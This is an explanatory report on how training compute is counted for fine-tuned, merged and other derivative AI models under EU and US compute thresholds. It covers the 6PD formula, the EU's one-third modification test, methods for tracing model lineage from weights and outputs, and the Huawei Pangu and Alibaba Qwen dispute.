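# Counting training compute for fine-tuned, merged and other derivative AI models

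## What is counted when a model is built from another model

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have used it to identify models whose developers have extra duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents. This approach is straightforward when a developer trains a model from scratch, but many developers start with an existing model, often one that another company trained and published, and change it, extend it or combine it with others. The result is a derivative model, and the model it started from is its base model.

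When a company builds a model from another model, somebody has to decide whether the operations used to train the base model count toward the new model's total, and whether the company that made the changes is now responsible for the result. A mistake can be expensive in the EU. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

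### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A trained model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a particular structure, called the architecture (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). During training, a computer runs data through the model, measures how far the output was from the right one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For a language model, the data are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model is trained to predict the next one. After trillions of repetitions, the weights contain what the model has learned.

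Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the full result of the original training without repeating any of it. Some companies publish their weights for download, a practice called open weights. Others keep them on their own servers and sell access, and some of these let customers adjust the model through an online interface. It is then unclear whether the customer or the company is modifying the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) leave this to case-by-case assessment, with control over the weights as one important factor.

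The first and usually the largest stage of training is pretraining, a long run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general abilities. Everything after it is called post-training. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or software score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that pretraining and fine-tuning consist of the same fundamental operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. Any accounting rule therefore has to set by convention where making a model ends and adjusting one begins, because the arithmetic is the same on both sides.

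The later stages have mostly used little compute compared with pretraining. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at usually around 1% of pretraining compute. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model at about 200%. A year later, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used roughly 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training.

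### Counting the operations

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. It measures work done and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a processor's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

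Nobody has to count operations one at a time. For most language models a short formula comes close:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute C is about 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Erben and colleagues get the factor of six by adding the operations in the forward and backward passes. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, essentially a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, in which the computer works out how to change each weight, takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

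Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 13.3 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.33 × 10^13, or about 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The formula leaves out some computation, chiefly the part that grows with the length of the texts. For Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. A more important adjustment applies to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights to process any given token, so P must count only those active weights. The Commission lets providers use the formula where it fits, or any other method that in their best judgement comes within 30% of the true figure.

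### Why regulators count operations

Regulators care about what a model can do and what harm might follow, and FLOP measure neither. According to Heim and Koessler, training compute correlates with loss (the model's error at prediction), loss correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk. None of the three correlations is tight, and they call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

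Supporters of training compute as a measure defend it despite its flaws, mostly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test. It is easy to calculate, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing trade secrets. It is also hard to manipulate, since a developer who cuts compute while keeping the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas a score on a particular test is easier to adjust. Compute also tracks the cost of training, so a high threshold excludes small developers. On a rather optimistic assumption about rental prices, Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost $7 million, and those for 10^26 cost $70 million. The European Commission adds that the figure combines the size of the model and the size of its training set, so it does not have to set a separate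 limit for each.

There is evidence that training compute tracks capability, but it is uneven. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, calls compute a useful proxy for capability and cites its link with benchmark performance. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models in which larger runs show lower loss. They also report that the correlation weakens once post-training is involved, and that compute is a poor guide to performance on any single task. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as fine-tuning, specialised small models and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) improve. Cravath (2026), a law firm, lists other measures regulators could use, including benchmark scores, revenue, numbers of users and types of use. Most of these are unavailable until the model exists,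 so Heim and Koessler want compute used only as a first filter, with direct tests of capability to determine which safeguards a model needs.

Three numbers recur:

- Above 10^23 FLOP, the Commission will normally treat a model that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, as a general-purpose AI model with basic documentation and copyright duties.
- Above 10^25 FLOP, under *Article 51*, as the AI Act Service Desk publishes it, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which puts it in the "systemic risk" class with the heaviest duties.
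- Above 10^26 operations, US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report to the government, and California's legislature reused the figure in a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed.

This reasoning applies less well to derivatives than to models trained from scratch. Researchers fitted the scaling laws, the measured relations between compute and loss, to pretraining, so no scaling law describes the sum of a base model's compute and that of two or three later rounds of fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler give this as their first reason for counting pretraining alone. Their second is that fine-tuning compute is too small to matter, and their third is that developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so re-measuring each version would be a heavy burden. They hold this position even though they accept estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as using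 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Their second reason is weaker now, given DeepSeek's 20%, but the third still holds.

In *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, on the AI Act Service Desk, the cumulative amount of computation covers activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission reads this broadly when deciding whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. For other general-purpose models, it counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating the weights. A model's "training compute" can therefore mean different totals under the same law.

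### Three rules for a derivative

A *cumulative count* adds the base model's training compute to that of every later modification. The Commission uses it to compare a model with the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A provider who starts from existing weights, or merges them in, must include the compute used to train those weights.

An *incremental count* includes only the compute spent on the modification, which the regulator compares with a fixed threshold. The vetoed California bill had such a rule. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a developer would have created a new covered model by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

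A *fraction test* takes effect when the compute used for a modification exceeds a set fraction of the base model's compute. The Commission chose one third as an indication that a downstream modifier (someone other than the original provider, and not working for it) has become a provider too. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed 15% as the point where the United States should start adding fine-tuning compute to the total.

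Suppose a company takes the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation, at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and trains it on another 4.17 trillion tokens. By the formula, the incremental count is 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The cumulative count is 1.05 × 10^25, just over that threshold. The ratio of new compute to original compute is 31%, slightly under one third. (Because the model's size is unchanged, this equals the ratio of the token counts, 4.17 trillion to 13.3 trillion.) The cumulative rule therefore puts the derivative in the most demanding class, while the other two rules place no obligations on the company that made it.

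Other starting points split the rules differently. The table sets the first two counts against 10^25 FLOP and the ratio against one third.

| Base (FLOP) | Modification (FLOP) | Cumulative count | Incremental count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25: over | 2.5 × 10^24: under | 31%: under |
| 4 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^25: over | 5 × 10^20: under | 0.001%: under |
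| 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^24: under | 5 × 10^23: under | 50%: over |
| 4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 5.2 × 10^25: over | 1.2 × 10^25: over | 30%: under |

The second row is a real case. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, built its Tülu 405B on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues estimate that one of its fine-tuning steps, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, some five orders of magnitude less than the base model's training compute. A cumulative count still puts the result at four times the EU threshold, and would do the same for a hobbyist who tuned the same weights over a weekend. In the third row, a fairly modest project on a modest base exceeds the fraction threshold but stays far below 10^25 FLOP. In the last row, a very large modification stays under the fraction threshold only because the base was even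 larger.

The results in the first row also depend heavily on the estimate of the base model's compute. If the base actually took 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, 7.5% less than the estimate, the cumulative count would drop to 9.9 × 10^24, below the threshold, and the ratio would rise to 34%, above one third. Both results would change, although the model is the same. An error of that size is well within the 30% that the Commission tolerates, and Erben and colleagues found that the two standard ways of estimating compute, one from the model's design and one from the hardware, differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. When a model is close to either threshold, the estimate for the base can therefore matter more than anything the modifier did.

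### What the model can do, and who answers for it

Much of the disagreement between the rules arises because they are used both to estimate how capable the finished model is and to decide who should be responsible for the duties that come with it.

A cumulative count, which includes the base model's training, is the natural choice when compute is used to guess a model's capability. The derivative in the running example benefits from all 17.5 trillion tokens, and a regulator who looked only at the last 4.17 trillion would take it for a much weaker model than it probably is. However, a sum over many different kinds of training may overstate or understate what the model can do.

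Compute is harder to count when the purpose is to assign responsibility. If the base model's compute counted in full against whoever modified the model last, each person who fine-tuned a large open-weight model would inherit its maker's duties, including duties to document a training run they had no part in and may know little about. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. An incremental count or a fraction test fits this purpose better because it is based on what the new party added. The test for responsibility also uses compute as a stand-in for a change in what the model can do, though, because the Commission justifies its one-third figure by saying it expects that much extra training to change the model significantly.

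Using both kinds of rule together can leave a gap. If the original provider carries out the extra 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training itself, the Commission counts the work towards the same model, the total passes 10^25, and the provider must notify. If an unrelated company does exactly the same training on the downloaded weights, it stays below one third and by that criterion does not become a provider. The weights could be identical in both cases, but in the second it is not obvious who would notify the Commission that a model above the threshold exists. CERRE links such problems to a broader mismatch, in that the AI Act is designed around a mostly linear chain from model to system to user, while developers increasingly build on one another's models in a web.

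### The order of work

To classify a derivative, someone has to work through five steps, and mistakes in the early ones carry forward.

1. Trace the ancestors. The modifier needs to know which models and training runs the weights descend from, a record called the lineage. The immediate base may itself be a derivative, and if two ancestors share a base, Erben and colleagues recommend counting that base once.
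2. Estimate what the base cost to train. If its developer has published the number of parameters and tokens, the formula is enough. If not, the modifier has to work from hardware and training time, or from whatever else is public.
3. Count the modification. This is usually the easy part, since the modifier ran the training and has the records. It still has to settle what belongs in the total, for instance whether to include the computation that generated artificial training data.
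4. Apply the rule, which means choosing the right one for the question at hand. In the running example a cumulative count of 1.05 × 10^25 bears on the model's class, and a ratio of 31% bears on whether the modifier is a provider.
5. Check the answer against capability. EU law leaves room for this in both directions: a provider above 10^25 FLOP may submit benchmark results and other evidence that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and the Commission may place a model in the systemic-risk class even though its compute is below the line.

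## Tracing a model's ancestors and estimating what the base cost to train

A developer who downloads a base model normally knows its name, but a regulator or customer may not. Even the developer can lose track of the ancestry if the base was itself derived from another model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on the hosting site Hugging Face, counts a model as derived only if it takes another model's weights and then trains, compresses or merges them. Using the same architecture or code is not enough. This strict definition suits compute accounting because a model inherits earlier training only through the weights.

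### What developers write down

The obvious place to look for a model's ancestors is its model card, the documentation page that its developer publishes with it. On Hugging Face, the card can include a "base_model" field, which the site uses to draw a model tree showing the base above its fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions. If every developer in the chain has filled in the field, tracing the ancestors takes a few minutes.

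Uploaders often don't declare a parent model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) counts 2.9 million model repositories on the site as of July 2026 and points out that the field for declaring a parent is optional and that nobody verifies it. It cites a 2025 study by Horwitz and colleagues, who found no documented parent for more than 60% of models and had to fill in missing links in the largest families by hand. The 60% is a rough guide to how much is missing, because it comes from an earlier, smaller collection and includes some models that were trained from scratch and so have no parent.

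The version of the base model can also be hard to identify. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) cites audits in which a few base architectures account for a vast share of the models, without consistent versioning or lineage tracking. A model card that names only "Mistral 7B" does not show whether the base was version 0.1 or 0.3. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, a fine-tuned model can match both versions so closely that its weights do not show which one it came from either.

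Licences supply some of the missing information about a model's ancestors. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who distributes a model built with Llama to start its name with "Llama". The same clause covers models trained on Llama's outputs, so the name does not prove that the developer reused Llama's weights. The Apache 2.0 licence, which Alibaba chose for Qwen2.5-14B, requires developers who pass on source code to keep its copyright notices.

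A model's files also contain clues to its ancestry. A downloadable model usually comes with a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and a configuration file, which lists the number of layers, their width and the vocabulary size. If two models match on all of these, that is a good reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that one descends from the other. OpenLLaMA has the same dimensions as Llama, but its developers trained it independently. Related models can also differ in these details. The developers of SOLAR-10.7B, for example, made it by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Upload dates can help show which of two related models came first, although *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that Hugging Face gave all its oldest models the same back-filled date.

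### Testing descent from the weights

Developers can leave the base out of the model card or lie about it, so researchers have looked for evidence of it in the weights. A file hash (a short code computed from a file's contents) identifies an exact copy, but *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes that it stops matching after any change to the weights. The tests below rely on similarities that survive further training.

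*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the order of a network's hidden units, the small computing elements inside each layer. Shuffling the units along with their connections does not change what the model does, so if two models started from separate random weights, unit 17 of one has no special relation to unit 17 of the other. Fine-tuning does not change this order. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matches line up in order more than chance would predict. It gives a p-value, the probability of a match at least this strong if the models were independent.

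They tried this on 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. Among the 210 possible pairs, they correctly identified all 69 that shared an origin. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion tokens on top of Llama 2's training, or 37.5% of the original amount. The evidence of descent can therefore survive a modification big enough to pass the EU's one-third mark. Deliberately shuffling the units defeats this test, so the researchers have a second one that realigns the units first. It also works across different architectures, but it doesn't give exact p-values.

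In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) compare models by their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. They compute these from products of the matrices in the attention layers (the parts of the model that relate tokens to one another), because some ways of disguising a model change the individual matrices but cancel out in the products. On 55 pairs of models, the better of their two variants reached an F1 score of 0.987, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. They chose each method's cut-off to work best on those same pairs, so scores on new models will probably be somewhat lower.

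Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that needs only a sample of the weights, about 100–300 MB for a 7-billion-parameter model instead of the full 15 GB. They consider a false accusation the worst possible error and set their thresholds accordingly. The tool picked the right parent for all 13 derivatives in their main test and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. With only 107 trials, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%, which would mean many false accusations on a site with millions of models. The tool found no match for SOLAR because it cannot yet compare models with different numbers of layers.

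A positive result from any of these tests can mean that one model descends from the other or that both descend from a third. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, also count two models as related if they only started from the same random weights, in which case neither inherited any training. A comparison of weights can show an investigator which model's training to look up, but it does not give a figure for tokens or FLOP.

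Tests that look for inherited weights cannot detect distillation, because the student model learns from the teacher's outputs and takes none of its weights. This matters less for the EU's count, because the European Commission does not require providers to include the compute that trained the teacher. It does want them to count the operations used to generate training data, unless the data are publicly accessible, so the total can still be too low if the teacher is undisclosed.

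### Testing descent from the answers

If a company offers a model only through an online interface, outsiders have to infer its ancestry from its outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same random prompts to the model, its possible parent and a set of control models, and record the next token each one produces. They conclude that the model is a derivative only if its tokens match the possible parent's significantly more often than they match any control model's.

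In tests on more than 600 models, 90–95% of the pairs the researchers flagged were real, and they found 80–90% of the real pairs. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than models near the 10^25 threshold. The researchers expect false alarms when two developers independently train on similar data or for the same specialised task, and misses when a developer has retrained the base heavily. The misses are a problem here because the accounting rules matter most for heavily retrained derivatives.

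*Forty Questions* (2026) has a good example of how far this kind of evidence goes. The company Writer has not named a base for its model Palmyra X5. In a comparison of one-word answers to 96 questions, the closest model to Palmyra X5 was Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, and the closest to Qwen3 235B was Palmyra X5. The paper concludes that the two answer alike and that this does not prove descent. (Writer did name a base for the successor, Palmyra x6: the open-weight model GLM-5.2.)

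Unusual knowledge shared by two models is more persuasive evidence that one derives from the other than general similarity is. In 2024 the developers of Llama3-V were suspected of copying another model, MiniCPM. Zhang and Goldstein recount that investigators asked about rare inscriptions on ancient Chinese oracle bones, which an independently trained model would have been unlikely to read the same way as MiniCPM. Outsiders can rarely use this method because they rarely know of anything so unusual in the parent model's training data.

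### Pangu and Qwen

The best-known dispute over lineage concerns Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that Huawei released on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on GitHub. The paper argued that Huawei had upcycled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, meaning that it had copied the smaller model's layers into a larger mixture-of-experts model and continued training.

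They computed the standard deviation of the weights, a measure of how widely the values spread, for each of the four attention matrices in every layer. This gives four curves running from the first layer to the last. They put the curves on a common scale and correlated Pangu's with those of Qwen2.5-14B. The four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927, while most other pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. They also looked at derivatives whose origin nobody disputes, including a model that Alibaba had upcycled, and found that the curves stayed similar. zhangxinyue (2025) adds that the post pointed to a leftover notice in Huawei's code, "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

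Huawei denied it the next day. Its research lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Huawei also said it had properly licensed and marked all open-source components in the code, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

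The copyright notice is weak evidence about the weights, because developers often reuse published code to run a model they trained themselves. The correlation is stronger evidence, but each curve contains only one number per layer, the main comparison covered just twelve models, and correlations within the Qwen family ran as high as 0.9, not far below 0.927. Pangu also uses a different tokenizer from Qwen. To explain this, Yoon and colleagues guess that Huawei randomly reset the parts of the model that no longer fitted.

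Later work has made the accusation more credible. Zhang and Goldstein tested the same standard-deviation method on a public benchmark of model pairs, and it classified 99.6% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues applied their singular-value method to Pangu and found that its closest matches were Qwen2.5-14B and a fine-tuned version of it, but wrote that confirmation would need further evidence. Two different measurements of the weights therefore suggest the same parent, so descent is plausible, perhaps likely. Neither study had access to training logs or to copies of the model saved early in the run, which would be far better evidence than a correlation or a denial for settling whether Pangu descends from Qwen.

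### Estimating what the base cost

Anyone who has identified a model's ancestors then needs a figure for their training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills in its database, describes three methods to use when the developer has not published a total.

Epoch prefers to count operations, which for a language model means the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. If the number of tokens is missing, it works from the hardware:

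C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieved. Developers often do not publish it, but Epoch gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. The number format can matter even more, since chips run faster at lower precision. The paper on MedBERT, a medical model, gives the chip and the training time but not the format, and Epoch thinks the format could change the estimate by a factor of four.

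Llama 2 70B, from 2023, is documented well enough to try both methods. Meta reported 1,720,320 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. From those hours, a peak of 312 trillion operations a second and 40% utilisation, Epoch AI estimates 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, gives 8.4 × 10^23, about 9% more. If the utilisation were unknown, the typical range of 30–50% would give a hardware estimate of between 5.8 × 10^23 and 9.7 × 10^23. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two methods to verify the figure a developer declares.

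When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch's last resort is to estimate compute from benchmark scores. For each of many benchmarks, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the undisclosed model's scores. For a derivative, these scores reflect everything that went into the finished model, so they cannot show how much of the compute belongs to the base and how much to the modification. Distinguishing the two would require testing the base separately.

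Epoch labels its figures by their 90% confidence range. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31.

The two models in the Pangu dispute show how much documentation matters. Qwen2.5-14B is the easier one to estimate. It has 14.7 billion parameters and Alibaba reports 18 trillion training tokens, so the formula gives 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A range of 1.5 to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP seems reasonable, because the formula leaves out post-training and some of the attention computation, and the token count is rounded.

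Pangu Pro MoE's training compute is harder to estimate. The model uses about 16 billion of its 72 billion parameters for each token, so the formula should use 16 billion. Yoon and colleagues give Huawei's token count as 13 trillion in one place and 15 trillion in another. Nobody outside Huawei knows for certain whether the total should include Qwen's training compute.

| Assumption about Pangu Pro MoE | Training compute (FLOP) |
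|---|---|
| From scratch, 13 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| From scratch, 15 trillion tokens | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Upcycled from Qwen2.5-14B, then 13 trillion tokens | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Upcycled from Qwen2.5-14B, then 15 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| From scratch, token count unknown | 0.3 to 3.5 × 10^24 |

The last row covers the case in which Huawei had published no token count and an outsider had to use one from other models. The Commission's guidelines list several small language models with token counts from 3.3 trillion to 36 trillion, a factor of eleven. When the token count is known, the largest uncertainty is the lineage, which roughly doubles the total.

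The dispute matters little for Huawei's own position under the EU's compute tests. Every figure in the table is well below 10^25, and if Huawei did start from Qwen, its own training came to at least 78% of the base's compute, so it would be past the one-third mark and count as a provider anyway. The dispute matters more to those who build on Pangu. If a company fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, that is 40% of a base of 1.25 × 10^24, which is above the one-third mark, but only 18% if the base's total includes Qwen's training.

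### How Epoch records derivatives

Epoch's database is the natural place to look up a base model, but its columns follow different conventions. The training compute column covers both pretraining and fine-tuning, including the compute used to train any pretrained base, and a separate column gives fine-tuning compute. The training time column excludes time spent on a previously published base. Multiplying a derivative's training time by its hardware's throughput will therefore not reproduce its training compute, and adding up the training compute of several derivatives counts a shared base several times.

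The EU's test compares the modification's compute with the base model's, so one has to subtract the modification from the total before dividing. In the running example, dividing by the full total would give 24% instead of 31%.

In most cases the data for this calculation are missing. Epoch names a base model for 709 of its 3,731 entries and gives fine-tuning compute for 260, so at least 449 derivatives have a known parent but no figure for fine-tuning compute. Epoch's staff thought these models worth researching, so data on an ordinary Hugging Face model are presumably scarcer.

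### How errors carry into the ratio

Suppose a company reports that its modification used one third of the base's compute, and that both figures are accurate to within 30%, the margin the Commission allows. The true ratio is lowest if the modification was really 30% smaller than reported and the base 30% larger:

33.3% × 0.7 / 1.3 ≈ 18%

With the errors reversed, it is 33.3% × 1.3 / 0.7, or about 62%. Both extremes are unlikely because each requires two maximum errors in opposite directions. Still, with these margins, we can be certain which side of one third the true ratio is on only if the reported ratio is below 18% or above 62%.

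The modifier usually knows its own compute well, so most of the error comes from the estimate of the base model's compute. In the next table, we assume that the modification compute is known exactly and that the reported ratio is again one third.

| Accuracy of the base estimate | True ratio could be |
|---|---|
| Within 30% | 26% to 48% |
| Within a factor of 3 (Epoch's "confident") | 11% to 100% |
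| Within a factor of 10 ("likely") | 3% to 333% |
| Within a factor of 31 ("speculative") | 1% to about 1,000% |

The fraction test is close to meaningless when the estimate of the base's compute is rated "likely" or "speculative", and the Commission provides substitute values for modifiers who cannot find out that figure. A cumulative count is less sensitive to such errors, because if the estimates for the base and the modification are each within 30% of the true value, so is their sum.

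If the modification doesn't change the model's size, the parameter count cancels out of the ratio, along with any error in it, and the company needs only the two token counts. If both runs used the same type of chip at similar utilisation, the company can use the ratio of chip-hours instead. Checking for these shortcuts first may save it from having to estimate either total.

A missing ancestor causes a different kind of error, one that is always in the same direction. Leaving out the model that the base was itself built on makes the denominator too small, so the ratio comes out too high and the cumulative count too low. A 30% margin is not enough to cover this error, as the Pangu figures show.

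### A minimum record

Most of this detective work would be unnecessary if developers published a few facts that they already have. A sensible minimum for any derivative would be:

| Entry | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Base | Exact name and version, with a hash of the weight files |
| Earlier ancestors | A link to the base's own record, or the word "none" or "unknown" |
| Each training stage | Tokens, parameters in use, FLOP, method of estimation and margin of error |
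| Data generated by other models | Which model, how many tokens it generated, how many the developer kept, and whether the data are public |

The hash cannot detect descent, but it is useful here because it identifies exactly which file the developer started from. Token and parameter counts belong next to the FLOP figure so that others can check it. The Commission already expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, so including the margin of error should take them little extra work. Developers could record this information in an existing kind of document, the AI bill of materials, which is a structured inventory of what went into a model. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) describes generating these inventories from Hugging Face metadata, which has a place for the base model.

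Generated data need counts of both the tokens generated and the tokens kept, because the Commission's cumulative count includes discarded output. Say the company in the running example kept one answer in ten from another 100-billion-parameter model, leaving a private training set of 0.1 trillion tokens. The other model would have generated about 1 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, that is 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8% on top of the company's own training run. An estimate based only on the kept tokens would be 0.8%.

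The words "none" and "unknown" are useful because an empty base-model field on Hugging Face can currently mean that the developer trained from scratch, forgot to fill it in, or did not want to name the base model.

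## Applying the EU's one-third test to a modified model

A company that has compute figures for both the base model and its own modification can work out whether the EU considers it the provider of a new model. The rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025. According to a recital of the AI Act (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law), developers may modify or fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but no article of the Act defines when that makes them the new model's provider.

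The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. But the European Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a modifier who departs from them can expect the Commission to dispute that approach.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The test applies to modifiers who are independent of the base model's original provider. If the original provider trains its own model further, or has someone else do it, the Commission treats the result as the same model. The test also applies only if the modifier places the modified model on the EU market. This includes offering it for download, through an online interface or inside a product, and using it internally in ways that are essential for serving customers or that affect people's rights.

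Such a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission points to the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after an overhaul meant to change its performance, purpose or type. To make "significant" measurable, it chose compute. If B is the base model's training compute and M is the compute spent on the modification, the modifier normally becomes a provider when

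M > B / 3

The Commission's guidelines call the one-third test an "indicative criterion", so compute is evidence of a significant change but not conclusive. Its General FAQ is less careful, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) states that factors other than compute could also make a change significant enough. A company at 10% could therefore be a provider if it had changed the model drastically, and a company at 40% could argue that its model barely differs from the base. Either would be hard to prove, because the Commission gives no other measure of significance.

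Many businesses that adapt a model never train it. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that sells chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The company wrote its own prompts, connected the chatbots to its customers' documents and sold the result under a new name. It was unsure whether this made it the provider of a general-purpose model, and concluded that it was not, because such a limited change barely alters the model's risk. The compute test gives the same answer, because the company did no training and so there is no M.

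### Why the Commission chose a fraction

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, originally planned a fixed threshold. Its draft *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025) proposed that a modifier would become a provider by using more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the 10^22 FLOP at which the Office then proposed to presume that a model is general-purpose. If the base model posed systemic risk, the threshold was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25.

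By July the Commission had raised the threshold for general-purpose models to 10^23 FLOP and made the test for modified models relative to the base model's training compute. Its reason follows from the formula C ≈ 6PD. For a given amount of data D, training compute C is proportional to the number of parameters P, so the same adaptation takes ten times as much compute on a model ten times the size. A fixed threshold would have covered people who adapt large models but exempted people who make the same change to small ones.

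The table below gives the number of extra training tokens at which a modifier would become a provider, calculated with the formula.

| Base model | Fixed amount (April draft) | One third of the base (July) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens | 146 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 18 trillion tokens | 38 billion | 6 trillion |
| Llama 2 70B, 2 trillion tokens | 7.9 billion | 0.67 trillion |
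| 100 billion parameters, 13.3 trillion tokens (running example) | 5.6 billion | 4.4 trillion |

With the fixed amount, a company adapting the 100-billion-parameter model would have been able to train on about a twenty-sixth as many tokens as one adapting the smallest model. The fraction instead sets the limit at a third of the base model's token count, regardless of the number of parameters.

The one-third test treats large and small models alike, as the Commission intended, but it allows more additional training on models that were already heavily trained. Qwen2.5-14B has about a fifth of the parameters of Llama 2 70B, but a modifier can train it on nine times as many tokens before becoming a provider. This difference could be justified because another trillion tokens probably changes a heavily trained model less, but the Commission doesn't make that argument.

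The Commission gives three reasons for imposing duties on modifiers who pass one third. It expects a modification of that size to change the model enough that regulators, and companies building on it, need to know about the change. It expects the modifier to have used enough new data to raise questions about copyright. For systemic-risk models, the Commission believes the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how the modification would change the risk. It cites no experiments to support these reasons. It concedes that few modifications may reach one third at present and describes the criterion as primarily forward-looking.

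The July version is far more lenient than the draft for most modifiers. For a base model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for becoming a provider rose from 3.3 × 10^21 to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a factor of 800. For a systemic-risk base model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, it rose from 3.3 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify that systemic-risk model and still fall short of one third, although the same compute would put a model trained from scratch in the systemic-risk class.

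### If the base's compute is unknown

Some modifiers cannot be expected to know B, for example because the original provider never disclosed it, and have no way to estimate it. The Commission gives them fixed values to use in place of B / 3:

- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25, if the base is a systemic-risk model
- 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of 10^23, if it is any other general-purpose model

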